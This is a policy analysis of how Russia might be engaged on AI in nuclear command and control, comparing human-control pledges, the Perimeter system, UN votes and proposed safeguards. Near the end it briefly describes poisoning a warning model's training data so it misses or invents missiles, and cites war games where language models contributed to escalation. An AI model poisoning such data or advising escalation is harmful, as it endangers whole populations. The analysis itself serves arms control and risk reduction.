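# Engaging Russia on AI in nuclear command and control: proposals and obstacles

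## What the nuclear powers have promised about human control

Nuclear command and control is the combination of people, procedures, sensors and communication links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Many writers call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence into the systems that supply it with information, but several governments have promised that people will stay in charge of nuclear use. Most of these promises are declaratory commitments, meaning public political statements with no legal force and no means of checking them.

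The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, known to diplomats as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint pledge on human control in 2022, and China and the United States affirmed a narrower principle in 2024. Russia has joined neither, though it described its own practice in a 2026 report to the treaty's members. Whether Russia could join a pledge depends partly on what it would be committing to, and the existing pledges differ more than the usual shorthand, "a human in the loop", suggests.

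### From detection to launch

The American chain of command is the best documented. Satellites and radars detect a missile launch, and analysts assess whether the signal is real, where the missiles came from and where they are heading. The president then takes advice from senior officials, military commanders and, depending on the crisis, allies. The president sends the order from the White House situation room or, when away, through the "nuclear football", which The Republic of Agora (2025) describes as a bag of more than 40 pounds holding communications equipment and a booklet of attack plans. Missile, submarine and bomber crews carry the order out. Other states disclose less. In *Nuclear Weapons*, the British defence minister Lord Coaker (2025) told Parliament that only the prime minister can authorise the use of Britain's nuclear weapons, but declined to give further detail.

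Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, points out that leaders might deliberate for days or weeks in one crisis and have only minutes in another. They have only minutes mainly when a state intends to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) also lists the five functions that US doctrine assigns to the system. Two of them, planning and force management, continue in peacetime, so software that helps choose targets can shape the options in the president's booklet long before any alarm.

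*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study, finds that discussion of AI in the nuclear command chain centres on warning, targeting and decision support. A model that sifts sensor data faster than analysts can might spot an attack earlier and give the leader more time. It might also report a false attack or miss a real one. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles; the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Developers of a modern replacement would have very little data to train it on, because there have been few nuclear crises.

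Having a person at the console is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because of automation bias. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, define it as over-trust that leads people to agree reflexively with a machine's recommendation. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous.

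Shanahan worries more about false confidence in the information that reaches the leader. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more intelligence and conventional systems feed into them. An error in one model can pass into the next, and the officials who read the final reports may not know that AI shaped them. According to Su and colleagues, the United States bases its option to launch under attack on warning from several independent sensors. If one model interpreted the data from all of them, two reports could agree because of the same error.

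During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to automate more of its response. Faster sensors can save minutes, but this helps little if the other side's weapons and decisions also speed up.

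In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. The open question is how much of the work leading up to a decision machines will do.

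### The pledges, in order

Britain was the first to make such a promise, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), published that June. The government said that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", and it encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. Ministers have kept to that formula since, and Pollard (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons*, repeated it to Parliament that March.

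Within weeks, France, the United Kingdom and the United States followed with a joint text, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that August's NPT Review Conference. They promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions about using nuclear weapons. The paper never mentions AI and presents the pledge as long-standing policy. In a separate clause that gets less attention, the three governments also promised to keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Russia could hardly have signed the document as it stood, because its opening paragraph condemned the invasion of Ukraine.

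In October 2022 the Biden administration made the pledge national policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) says the United States will "in all cases" keep a human "in the loop". The commitment again covers "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", here decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that a White House framework of October 2024 prohibited federal agencies from using AI in any way that would remove the human from those actions, with no waivers.

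When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, China joined the United States in affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. He saw a longer-term danger in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on anything in the field. Asked whether Donald Trump would honour the statement, Sullivan said he had no assurance that he would.

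Congress put a version of this promise into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's factsheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes this provision and records that the Trump administration reaffirmed the policy in May, in its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to begin or end nuclear use. The American pledge has therefore survived a change of party in the White House, which was far from certain in late 2024.

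### What each wording covers

The texts look alike until one lays them against the chain. The table gives a literal reading of each.

| Text | Detection and assessment | Advice | Decision | Transmission and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK strategy, June 2022 | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not specified |
| US-UK-French paper, August 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Yes, where "critical" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |
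| US posture review, October 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Yes, where "critical" | Yes | Yes, where "critical" |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Section 1638, clause on human action | No | No | Assumed | Yes |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose that an AI model combines satellite and radar data and reports, with high confidence, that a large attack is under way. Advisers pass the report on without any analyst looking at the raw data, and the president, with a few minutes left to decide, orders retaliation. This would be consistent with the Biden-Xi principle, because a human decided to use nuclear weapons. It would still breach the 2022 pledges if assessing the warning counts as an action "critical to informing" the decision, and it is hard to think of a more critical one.

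The last step could be automated instead. Analysts would check the warning and the president would decide, but software would then pass the order straight to the missiles, with no crew to act on it. This would again be consistent with the Biden-Xi principle, but not with the 2022 pledges or section 1638, which both require people to take part in execution. A leader who had told a machine in advance to fire if certain sensors were triggered might even claim that the human decision had already been made.

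The wider wording is clearly better, but the word "critical" is a weakness because, as Su and colleagues note, governments have not yet fully specified which actions must stay in human hands. If the first example included an analyst who glanced at the model's output and clicked to confirm, the 2022 pledge would appear to be satisfied, but automation bias would be unchanged. The 2026 American text drops "all actions critical to". One could read that as stricter, since no threshold remains, or as looser, since a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president might be enough.

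A system has a human "in the loop" when it cannot act until a person has authorised the action. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, concerns weapons that need an operator to select and authorise targets. A model that classifies radar tracks selects no targets and fires nothing, so it is unclear what a human in its loop would do, for example whether they would have to approve every classification or see the data behind it. "Human control", the phrase Biden and Xi used, is even less precise, and Su and colleagues observe that each country may understand it as in the loop, on the loop or some other arrangement. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on putting the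 principle into practice.

### Attempts to widen the circle

The United States first tried to spread the pledge through a general code for military AI. In February 2023 it launched a Political Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces that version's nuclear clause, which followed the 2022 formula almost word for word. The clause had been dropped by November, when the United States announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration. Steene and Jenks, one of whom helped to develop the declaration, print the final text in full, and none of its ten measures mentions nuclear weapons.

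The objection came from states without nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, their officials worried in closed meetings that insisting on human control might make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a human ordered it. This is a serious concern for governments that want no one to make that decision at all, and the next REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, seems to have addressed it. Its "Blueprint for Action" (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024) restores the 2022 wording and adds that it is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons".

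About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the Blueprint, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported. China did not, and the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The text from the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, omits the clause and makes no reference to nuclear weapons, though it calls for AI decision-support systems to "support, not replace" human judgement. Only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. The summits have brought the principle to a wider audience but have not consistently endorsed it for nuclear weapons.

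In May 2024 the United States also directly asked China and Russia to commit to human control of nuclear weapons. Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told an online briefing that the United States, Britain and France had all made a clear commitment. "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation," he said, according to a Reuters report quoted in Thubron's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia that AI will never control their nuclear weapons*. Dean added that such a statement would also be welcome from the P5 as a group.

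China answered six months later in Lima, only weeks after it had turned down the Blueprint. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said that was a question for Beijing. The wording may partly explain the change, since the Lima sentence requires much less than the Seoul one and implies nothing about how China runs its warning systems. Russia first made a comparable statement about nuclear weapons in its report to the 2026 conference, and did so unilaterally.

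## What Russia says and how its command system works

Russia has said little in public about AI in nuclear command. Its position must be inferred from a comment on military AI, a short passage in its 2026 report to NPT members and an explanation of a vote at the United Nations. None of these describes how far Russia has automated its command system. The best evidence on that comes from retired Soviet officers and independent researchers, and much of it is decades old.

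### Official statements

Russia submitted the comment on military AI in response to resolution 79/239, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 2024. In the unofficial translation that the Arms Control Association quotes, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. Russia suggested several ways to exercise control, but it opposed writing "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and similar phrases into international agreements, on the ground that international law does not clearly define them. For the same reason, it objected to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability", which are roughly the properties an engineer would want to test.

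The complaint has some merit, since the word "critical" in the 2022 Western pledge is no better defined. But diplomats usually settle the meaning of a term by negotiating over it, and Russia has treated the lack of a definition as a reason not to start talks.

Russia addressed human control of nuclear weapons in its national report to the NPT Review Conference, submitted before the conference opened on 27 April 2026. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, quotes Russia's statement that its doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. Russia then says it ensures that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, including through strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the next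 sentence, in which Russia calls this approach "an immutable constant" against the backdrop of technological progress. The passage does not name AI, and the mention of technological progress is its closest reference to it.

Russia's phrase "the field of nuclear weapons" could be broader than the Western pledge, covering everything from warning to maintenance. But the only stage Russia names is the president's decision, and a "decisive role" is a lower standard than human control of every critical action. Russia's description would still be accurate if a president ordered retaliation based on an AI warning that no one had checked, and arguably even if software then carried out the order. Read literally, the Russian text is about as strong as the Biden-Xi principle.

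The translation is also uncertain. The Arms Control Association's version has "strict oversight" by the leadership where *Messages from Moscow* has "strict control", probably because the Russian noun *kontrol* can mean either supervision or command. Anyone drafting a joint text on "human control" would face the same ambiguity.

The Western governments wrote "we will maintain", whereas Russia described what it already does and cited its own doctrine, which its president can rewrite by decree. The difference matters politically because signatories to a joint statement can cite its text and ask each other what they mean by it, and Russia has given no other government that opportunity.

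Russia also does not appear to have supplied the statement that the American official Paul Dean requested in May 2024, and neither side has reported a private reply. *Messages from Moscow* describes the 2026 passage as the first of its kind known to its author. It calls the passage encouraging, partly because Brazil and the Non-Aligned Movement were asking for such commitments in their own conference papers.

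### Perimeter

Much of the doubt about Russia's assurance comes from Perimeter, the Soviet-built system often called "Dead Hand". Soviet planners feared that an American first strike would kill the leadership before anyone could order retaliation, and Perimeter was their answer. The fullest accounts in English are David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and an article by Nicholas Thompson in *Wired* the same year. Both rely heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had worked on the system. Taken together, they describe roughly this sequence:

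1. In a crisis, senior leaders or the General Staff switch the system on. Until then it lies largely dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, ground shocks and radiation.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it leaves the decision to the leadership.
4. If the links are dead and the sensors have registered explosions, authority to launch passes to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker.
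5. The crew fires command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly across the country, they broadcast the launch order to whatever nuclear missiles have survived.

The Soviet Union tested the last step in November 1984, when a command missile transmitted an order that launched an intercontinental missile. It put the system on duty in early 1985.

In this account, people act twice, first when leaders activate the system and again when the crew launches. Hoffman reports that the designers considered a version with no crew but that the leadership rejected it. But Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a 1992 interview for a Pentagon-funded history that leaders would activate the system only in a crisis, and that it would then launch the missiles automatically when its sensors were triggered. Viktor Surikov,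 a missile specialist, told the same researchers that the military leadership had rejected a fully automatic design. Yarynich's version is probably right because it is the most detailed and fits Surikov's, though it is still largely one man's testimony about the 1980s.

Russian officers have confirmed that Perimeter outlived the Soviet Union. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that it existed and was on combat duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Neither explained what had changed, so analysts can only infer from the Soviet design that Russia still keeps a crew in the bunker. There is no public evidence that Perimeter uses machine learning.

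*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, defines AI in nuclear command as systems trained on large datasets rather than systems that follow pre-programmed rules. Perimeter as Yarynich described it follows pre-programmed rules, so under this definition it would fall outside a pledge restricted to AI but within a pledge about human control of any launch.

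Perimeter is also hard to reconcile with Russia's statement that the president takes the decision, because it is meant to work when the president can no longer decide. Russia could reply that switching the system on is the decision. That would be a human decision of a kind, but it would be made before anyone knew whether an attack was coming.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an ambiguous warning would feel less pressure to launch at once, because he could activate the system and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the sensors and the bunker crew interpreting a catastrophe correctly, and the system will not reassure an adversary who does not know how it works. Russian politicians have also found the mystery useful. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded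 to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

### Early warning and uncrewed weapons

Perimeter is a fallback. Ordinarily, satellites detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, ground radars track it once it comes above their horizon, and a warning centre near Moscow assesses the data and alerts the leadership. The president can then authorise a launch through a briefcase known as the Cheget. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff are believed to have one each, but it is unclear whether the president needs their agreement. Researchers such as Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, have pieced this account together from memoirs, technical histories and the Russian press.

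Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, lists reliable information about a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use. This allows Russia to launch on warning, so what counts as "reliable" matters a great deal.

Technical faults and human error have both caused failures in the system before. The Oko satellite system produced the false alarm of 1983. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's briefcase. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews, a failure that better software would not have prevented. Accounts differ on how dangerous the episode was.

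The last Oko satellites stopped working in 2014, and Russia launched the first of their replacements, called Tundra, only in November 2015. In between, it had to rely on radars alone for warning. This suggests Russia's posture can function without satellite warning, although the gap may only show that the programme was late.

Russia has not disclosed whether the newer satellites and radars use machine learning. Saltini's *AI and nuclear command control and communications* (2024) finds that nuclear-weapon states already use older techniques, broadly classed as AI, in their command systems, but treats modern deep-learning models as a different and larger problem. Russian warning radars almost certainly sort their tracks automatically, because modern radars generally do, but anything beyond that is guesswork.

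Automation is easier to see in some of Russia's new weapons. In November 2025, the American delegate told a UN committee that Russia had tested its nuclear-powered cruise missile and Poseidon while the committee was in session (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. It would have to navigate largely by itself, perhaps for days, because radio signals penetrate seawater poorly. People who decided to launch it might therefore have little or no ability to call it back. Pledges about the decision to use nuclear weapons do not address this problem.

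### What Russian specialists write

Russian officers and scholars discuss these questions in print more freely than the government does. The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveys Russian military and international relations journals. The military journals cover early warning, the command of nuclear forces and the auxiliary tasks of managing them, mostly as technical problems. The international relations journals cover strategic stability and arms control. People who write about AI in the command system only occasionally write about arms control as well.

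The survey gives some support to the official complaint about terminology, concluding that the lack of a common language complicates discussion inside Russia as well as with other countries. The complaint is therefore less likely to be purely a diplomatic tactic, though it can be both a tactic and a response to a real problem.

Writers on strategic stability tend to regard AI as destabilising. One concern in the Russian literature is that an adversary could use AI-enabled drones against nuclear forces or their command infrastructure. Ukrainian drones have since struck an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, in May 2024, and bombers at several strategic airbases, in June 2025. Ukrainian officials said they had used AI to help guide the drones in the June 2025 operation. Russian generals may therefore worry about an enemy's AI-enabled conventional weapons at least as much as about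 AI in their own warning software, the risk the Western pledges were written to address.

This literature is still a limited guide to policy. It shows what officers are willing to argue in public, but the General Staff may be buying something quite different.

### The General Assembly's demand

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. In it, member states demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI-equipped systems would "not autonomously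 initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and called for common understandings and confidence-building measures to be developed in existing forums. The resolution is not legally binding, and Mexico stressed that it created no new mechanism and cost nothing.

Its preamble takes note of the declarations by China and the United States in 2024 and by France and the United Kingdom in 2022, and urges others to make similar ones. Russia was the only P5 country not listed.

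The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Three of the opponents had already promised human control, so a vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a government rejects the principle.

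Russia gave its reasons on 30 October, before the committee vote, and UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) records them in English. Its delegate argued that states should not separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability, and that the discussion should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons because it touched on extremely sensitive matters. Russia also considered the initiative premature because countries had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and it argued that any declaration made without one would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

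Mexico's draft called for those same common understandings, which weakens the charge that it was premature. Russia also made its own declaration within six months, in words at least as open to interpretation as the draft's, but Russia alone decides what "a decisive role" means. Its preference for talks among nuclear-armed states looks more promising, but in the same NPT report Russia ruled out pursuing risk-reduction measures through the P5, according to *Messages from Moscow*.

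The other nuclear powers objected for different reasons. According to RSIS, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan thought the draft neglected risks outside the command system and overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states run their systems and what they disclose. The wording may also have been an obstacle for the three Western states, because the Assembly demanded control and oversight of entire command systems, while their own pledge covers only "critical" actions.

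Some non-nuclear states had doubts as well. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour, but UN Transcripts show that it complained that the text did not address the specific problems of keeping human control over nuclear weapons or explain how the follow-up should proceed. Egypt regretted that Mexico had diluted the draft to win over nuclear-weapon states that "still elected to turn their back".

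The nuclear powers resisted even discussing the subject further. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records a separate Assembly vote on the paragraph that put it on the agenda for autumn 2026. The paragraph passed by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. There is no public report of a follow-up resolution from the 2026 session, but this is weak evidence that none passed, since committee votes on disarmament attract little coverage.

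Russia and the United States both voted in committee against a companion resolution on military AI in general, although the United States had supported a similar text a year earlier. The resolution led to informal exchanges among states in 2026, which Kimball describes as inconclusive.

### Autonomous weapons

Russia and the United States again took the same side in autumn 2026, on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have argued about human control longest in the Geneva talks on these weapons, although the talks take place under a convention on conventional arms and do not cover nuclear command.

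*Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), an article on the Russian news site Lenta.ru, relays a *Washington Post* report on the session of 31 August to 4 September. The *Post* reported that the two countries had effectively blocked preparation of a binding agreement and had secured the removal of several provisions on human control. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that they were correcting the draft by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law. He said everyone values human dignity, but asked how it could be turned into a treaty provision. In a second Lenta.ru interview, *Раскрыта главная особенность использования Россией ИИ в военной сфере* (2026), Kozyulin said that, in Moscow's view, AI does not relieve people, commanders or the state of responsibility.

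Kozyulin does not speak for the government, but his account matches Russia's comment to the UN. Both start with who is responsible for an attack, whereas the provisions Russia resists concern how a system must work beforehand. Assigning responsibility afterwards is a reasonable basis for prosecuting a war crime, but courts might not survive a mistaken nuclear launch, and the approach is much less useful for preventing one.

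When the convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November, most of the 128 parties wanted to negotiate binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, arguing that existing humanitarian law was enough, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was still holding up the talks on the final day. The members eventually committed to developing regulations by 2028 but left open whether these would be legally binding, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

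## What a shared understanding with Russia could contain

Russia opposes binding rules on autonomous weapons, and it thinks it is too early for a text on nuclear command while key terms have no agreed meaning. Most measures that experts have proposed try to work around one or both objections. They range from a one-sentence statement on human control, which Russia could sign without changing anything it does, to regular reports on how its nuclear forces use AI.

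### A joint declaration

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, proposed in its 2021 final report that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such promises. They argued that the promises could still help, because a government has a reason to automate its launch decisions if it suspects its rival of doing so, and the promises could reduce that suspicion.

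The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain*, written with the think tank Strategic Foresight Group, proposes a broader understanding. It draws on talks between 2022 and 2024 among experts from all five NPT nuclear-weapon states, including Russia. The five states would first issue joint political declarations accepting human control, transparency, explainability and compliance with humanitarian law. Each state would then audit the AI in its own command system and improve its crisis communications. Technical officials would meet periodically, and senior leaders at least once every two years. The organisers of the talks believed that no state yet used AI for actual command functions. They were more concerned about faulty or manipulated warning systems, and about models trained on poor synthetic data.

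"Explainability" is one of the words Russia has refused to accept in international agreements, so the presence of Russian experts is weak evidence that Moscow would sign. The meetings would also need a new mandate, because the dialogue among experts and young scholars that the five governments already sponsor does not cover AI and nuclear weapons (Future of Life Institute, 2025, full brief).

The European Leadership Network, a London think tank, held a separate series of confidential discussions, funded by the US State Department, with experts from the same five countries. In two tabletop exercises, participants explored how a crisis might develop if one side believed the other had put AI into its command system. Alice Saltini's report, *AI and nuclear command control and communications*, found that all five states accepted the idea of a human in the loop, but it was unclear how far they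 meant the same thing by it. All five also saw value in AI for early threat detection and decision support, stages that a narrow declaration would not cover.

Russia and the other P5 states could write the definitions together. They already have a joint glossary of nuclear terms, and the European Leadership Network's survey of Russian writing suggests adding a section on AI. It also suggests "fear-mapping", in which officials would list the accidents they worry about and work out how to prevent each one. The glossary is an obvious place to start because Russia's stated objection is to undefined terms. If Russia refused to work on it, that might suggest it has other objections.

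Russia would probably give up little by joining a declaration. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". According to Su and colleagues, who translate the interview, his reason was that the force had not yet fully studied the AI it was introducing even for routine tasks. The word "currently" leaves room for a change of position, which a joint declaration would make more awkward. But the declaration would rule out only giving a machine the authority to launch, and other governments would learn of a breach only through espionage or a leak.

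### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a state's own examination of its nuclear systems for ways they could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that the former senator Sam Nunn co-founded, wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one. The term "fail-safe" goes back to the US Air Force of the 1950s. Bombers sent up on alert would turn back unless they received a specific instruction to continue, so a broken radio would stop an attack. *Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the idea to a 1958 memorandum.

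Only the United States is known to have comprehensively reviewed its safeguards against unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear launch. An independent commission carried out the first review between 1990 and 1992. According to China-US Focus, it found that coded control devices on nuclear weapons at sea, and devices to destroy a missile after launch, could reduce the risk of such a launch. The Navy added coded controls to its Trident missiles later that decade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing* records that Congress ordered a second review, which was completed in 2024. By October 2025, Berghofer writes, the Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the second review's findings.

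Su and colleagues want future reviews to cover technical failures in AI models and threats to information security. Reviewers at a warning centre, for instance, could run a model on data from past false alarms, or on deliberately corrupted data, and check what it showed the duty officer.

NTI and four partner networks set out their latest position in a February 2026 statement, the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use*. They stress that stronger national safeguards need no negotiation, treaty or verification. They also asked the P5 to consider a joint statement supporting the idea at the NPT Review Conference, but Russia ruled out risk reduction through the P5, and the conference ended without an agreed outcome. The campaign seems to have little presence in Moscow. NTI lists workshops in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United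 Kingdom, but none in Russia. Of the dozens of signatories to the February statement, the only one listed under Russia is an independent researcher who is also listed under Greece.

Russia could still conduct a review in secret and benefit from it even if no one else followed, because a fault in Russian warning systems endangers Russia first. The review would reassure other governments only if Moscow published something about it. Berghofer offers France as a model. The French defence code publicly explains how the state separates responsibility for securing nuclear weapons from responsibility for carrying out an order to use them, and the government reports to parliament on these arrangements. Berghofer admits that Russia might not reciprocate if Western states disclosed more.

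### A promise not to interfere

A Russian officer who finds foreign code in an early-warning network cannot easily tell whether it is there to collect intelligence or to blind the radars before an attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) therefore recommends that the United States and Russia not interfere with each other's nuclear weapons, command and warning systems. The proposal came out of talks between American and Russian experts that began in Moscow in 2019 and continued online through 2021, although the participants did not necessarily endorse every recommendation. Another proposal from the talks would require any cyber operation that might disrupt a state's nuclear deterrent to be approved at the same level as nuclear use, which in the United States means by the president.

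One precedent is a rule in US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties that long barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other means its counterpart used to check compliance. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic forces, included this rule and expired in February 2026. The European Leadership Network's survey raises the question of whether states could extend the principle to AI in nuclear systems and agree which targets are off limits.

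A shared understanding on AI would have to protect data as well as computers. Someone who added doctored examples to a model's training data could make it miss a missile, or detect one that was not there, without entering the warning centre. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggest a norm against such "data poisoning" where safety depends on the data.

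This proposal probably addresses Russian fears more directly than a declaration on human control does. The victim of a breach also has some chance of discovering it. But the NTI participants acknowledged that reliable verification might be impossible, and a third country could plant code that looked American or Russian. In their later study, Su and colleagues suggest dedicated hotlines for AI-related operations, which would at least let one side ask the other about anything suspicious it found. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a similar link for cyber incidents.

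Both countries would also have to forgo valuable intelligence, unless they could agree on how to distinguish spying from interference. A bilateral promise would not bind Ukraine, whose drones have already hit a Russian early-warning radar.

### Technical limits

Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, went further in a speech in Italy in July 2026, proposing that AI used to assist warning and launch systems "remain physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". This would mean that no cable, radio link or shared computer could carry a model's output to the equipment that authorises a launch. A person would have to assess the output and pass on their judgement by another route. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), published that September, he proposed that the major nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automated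 barriers that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation.

The separation rule could affect Perimeter. In Valery Yarynich's account, the system's sensors help determine when launch authority passes to the bunker crew. If Russia used machine learning to interpret the sensor data, an AI model would help decide who could launch. That would arguably break the rule even though people would still fire the missiles. The older, pre-programmed version would not break it.

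Kimball would also bar AI-assisted software from selecting targets for nuclear war plans, or for "adaptive targeting", in which planners choose new targets as a war unfolds. The ban is meant to prevent a leader who has only minutes to decide from choosing among options devised by an algorithm. It would require at least as much of Washington as of Moscow. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, though he was describing data analysis and did not mention targeting.

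Some American analysts want more AI in nuclear planning. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the US military should use large language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. Planners who could better predict an adversary's reaction might avoid provoking it. But Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which language models showed potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use. Those tests are a poor guide to how current models would advise a planner, because they all predate them.

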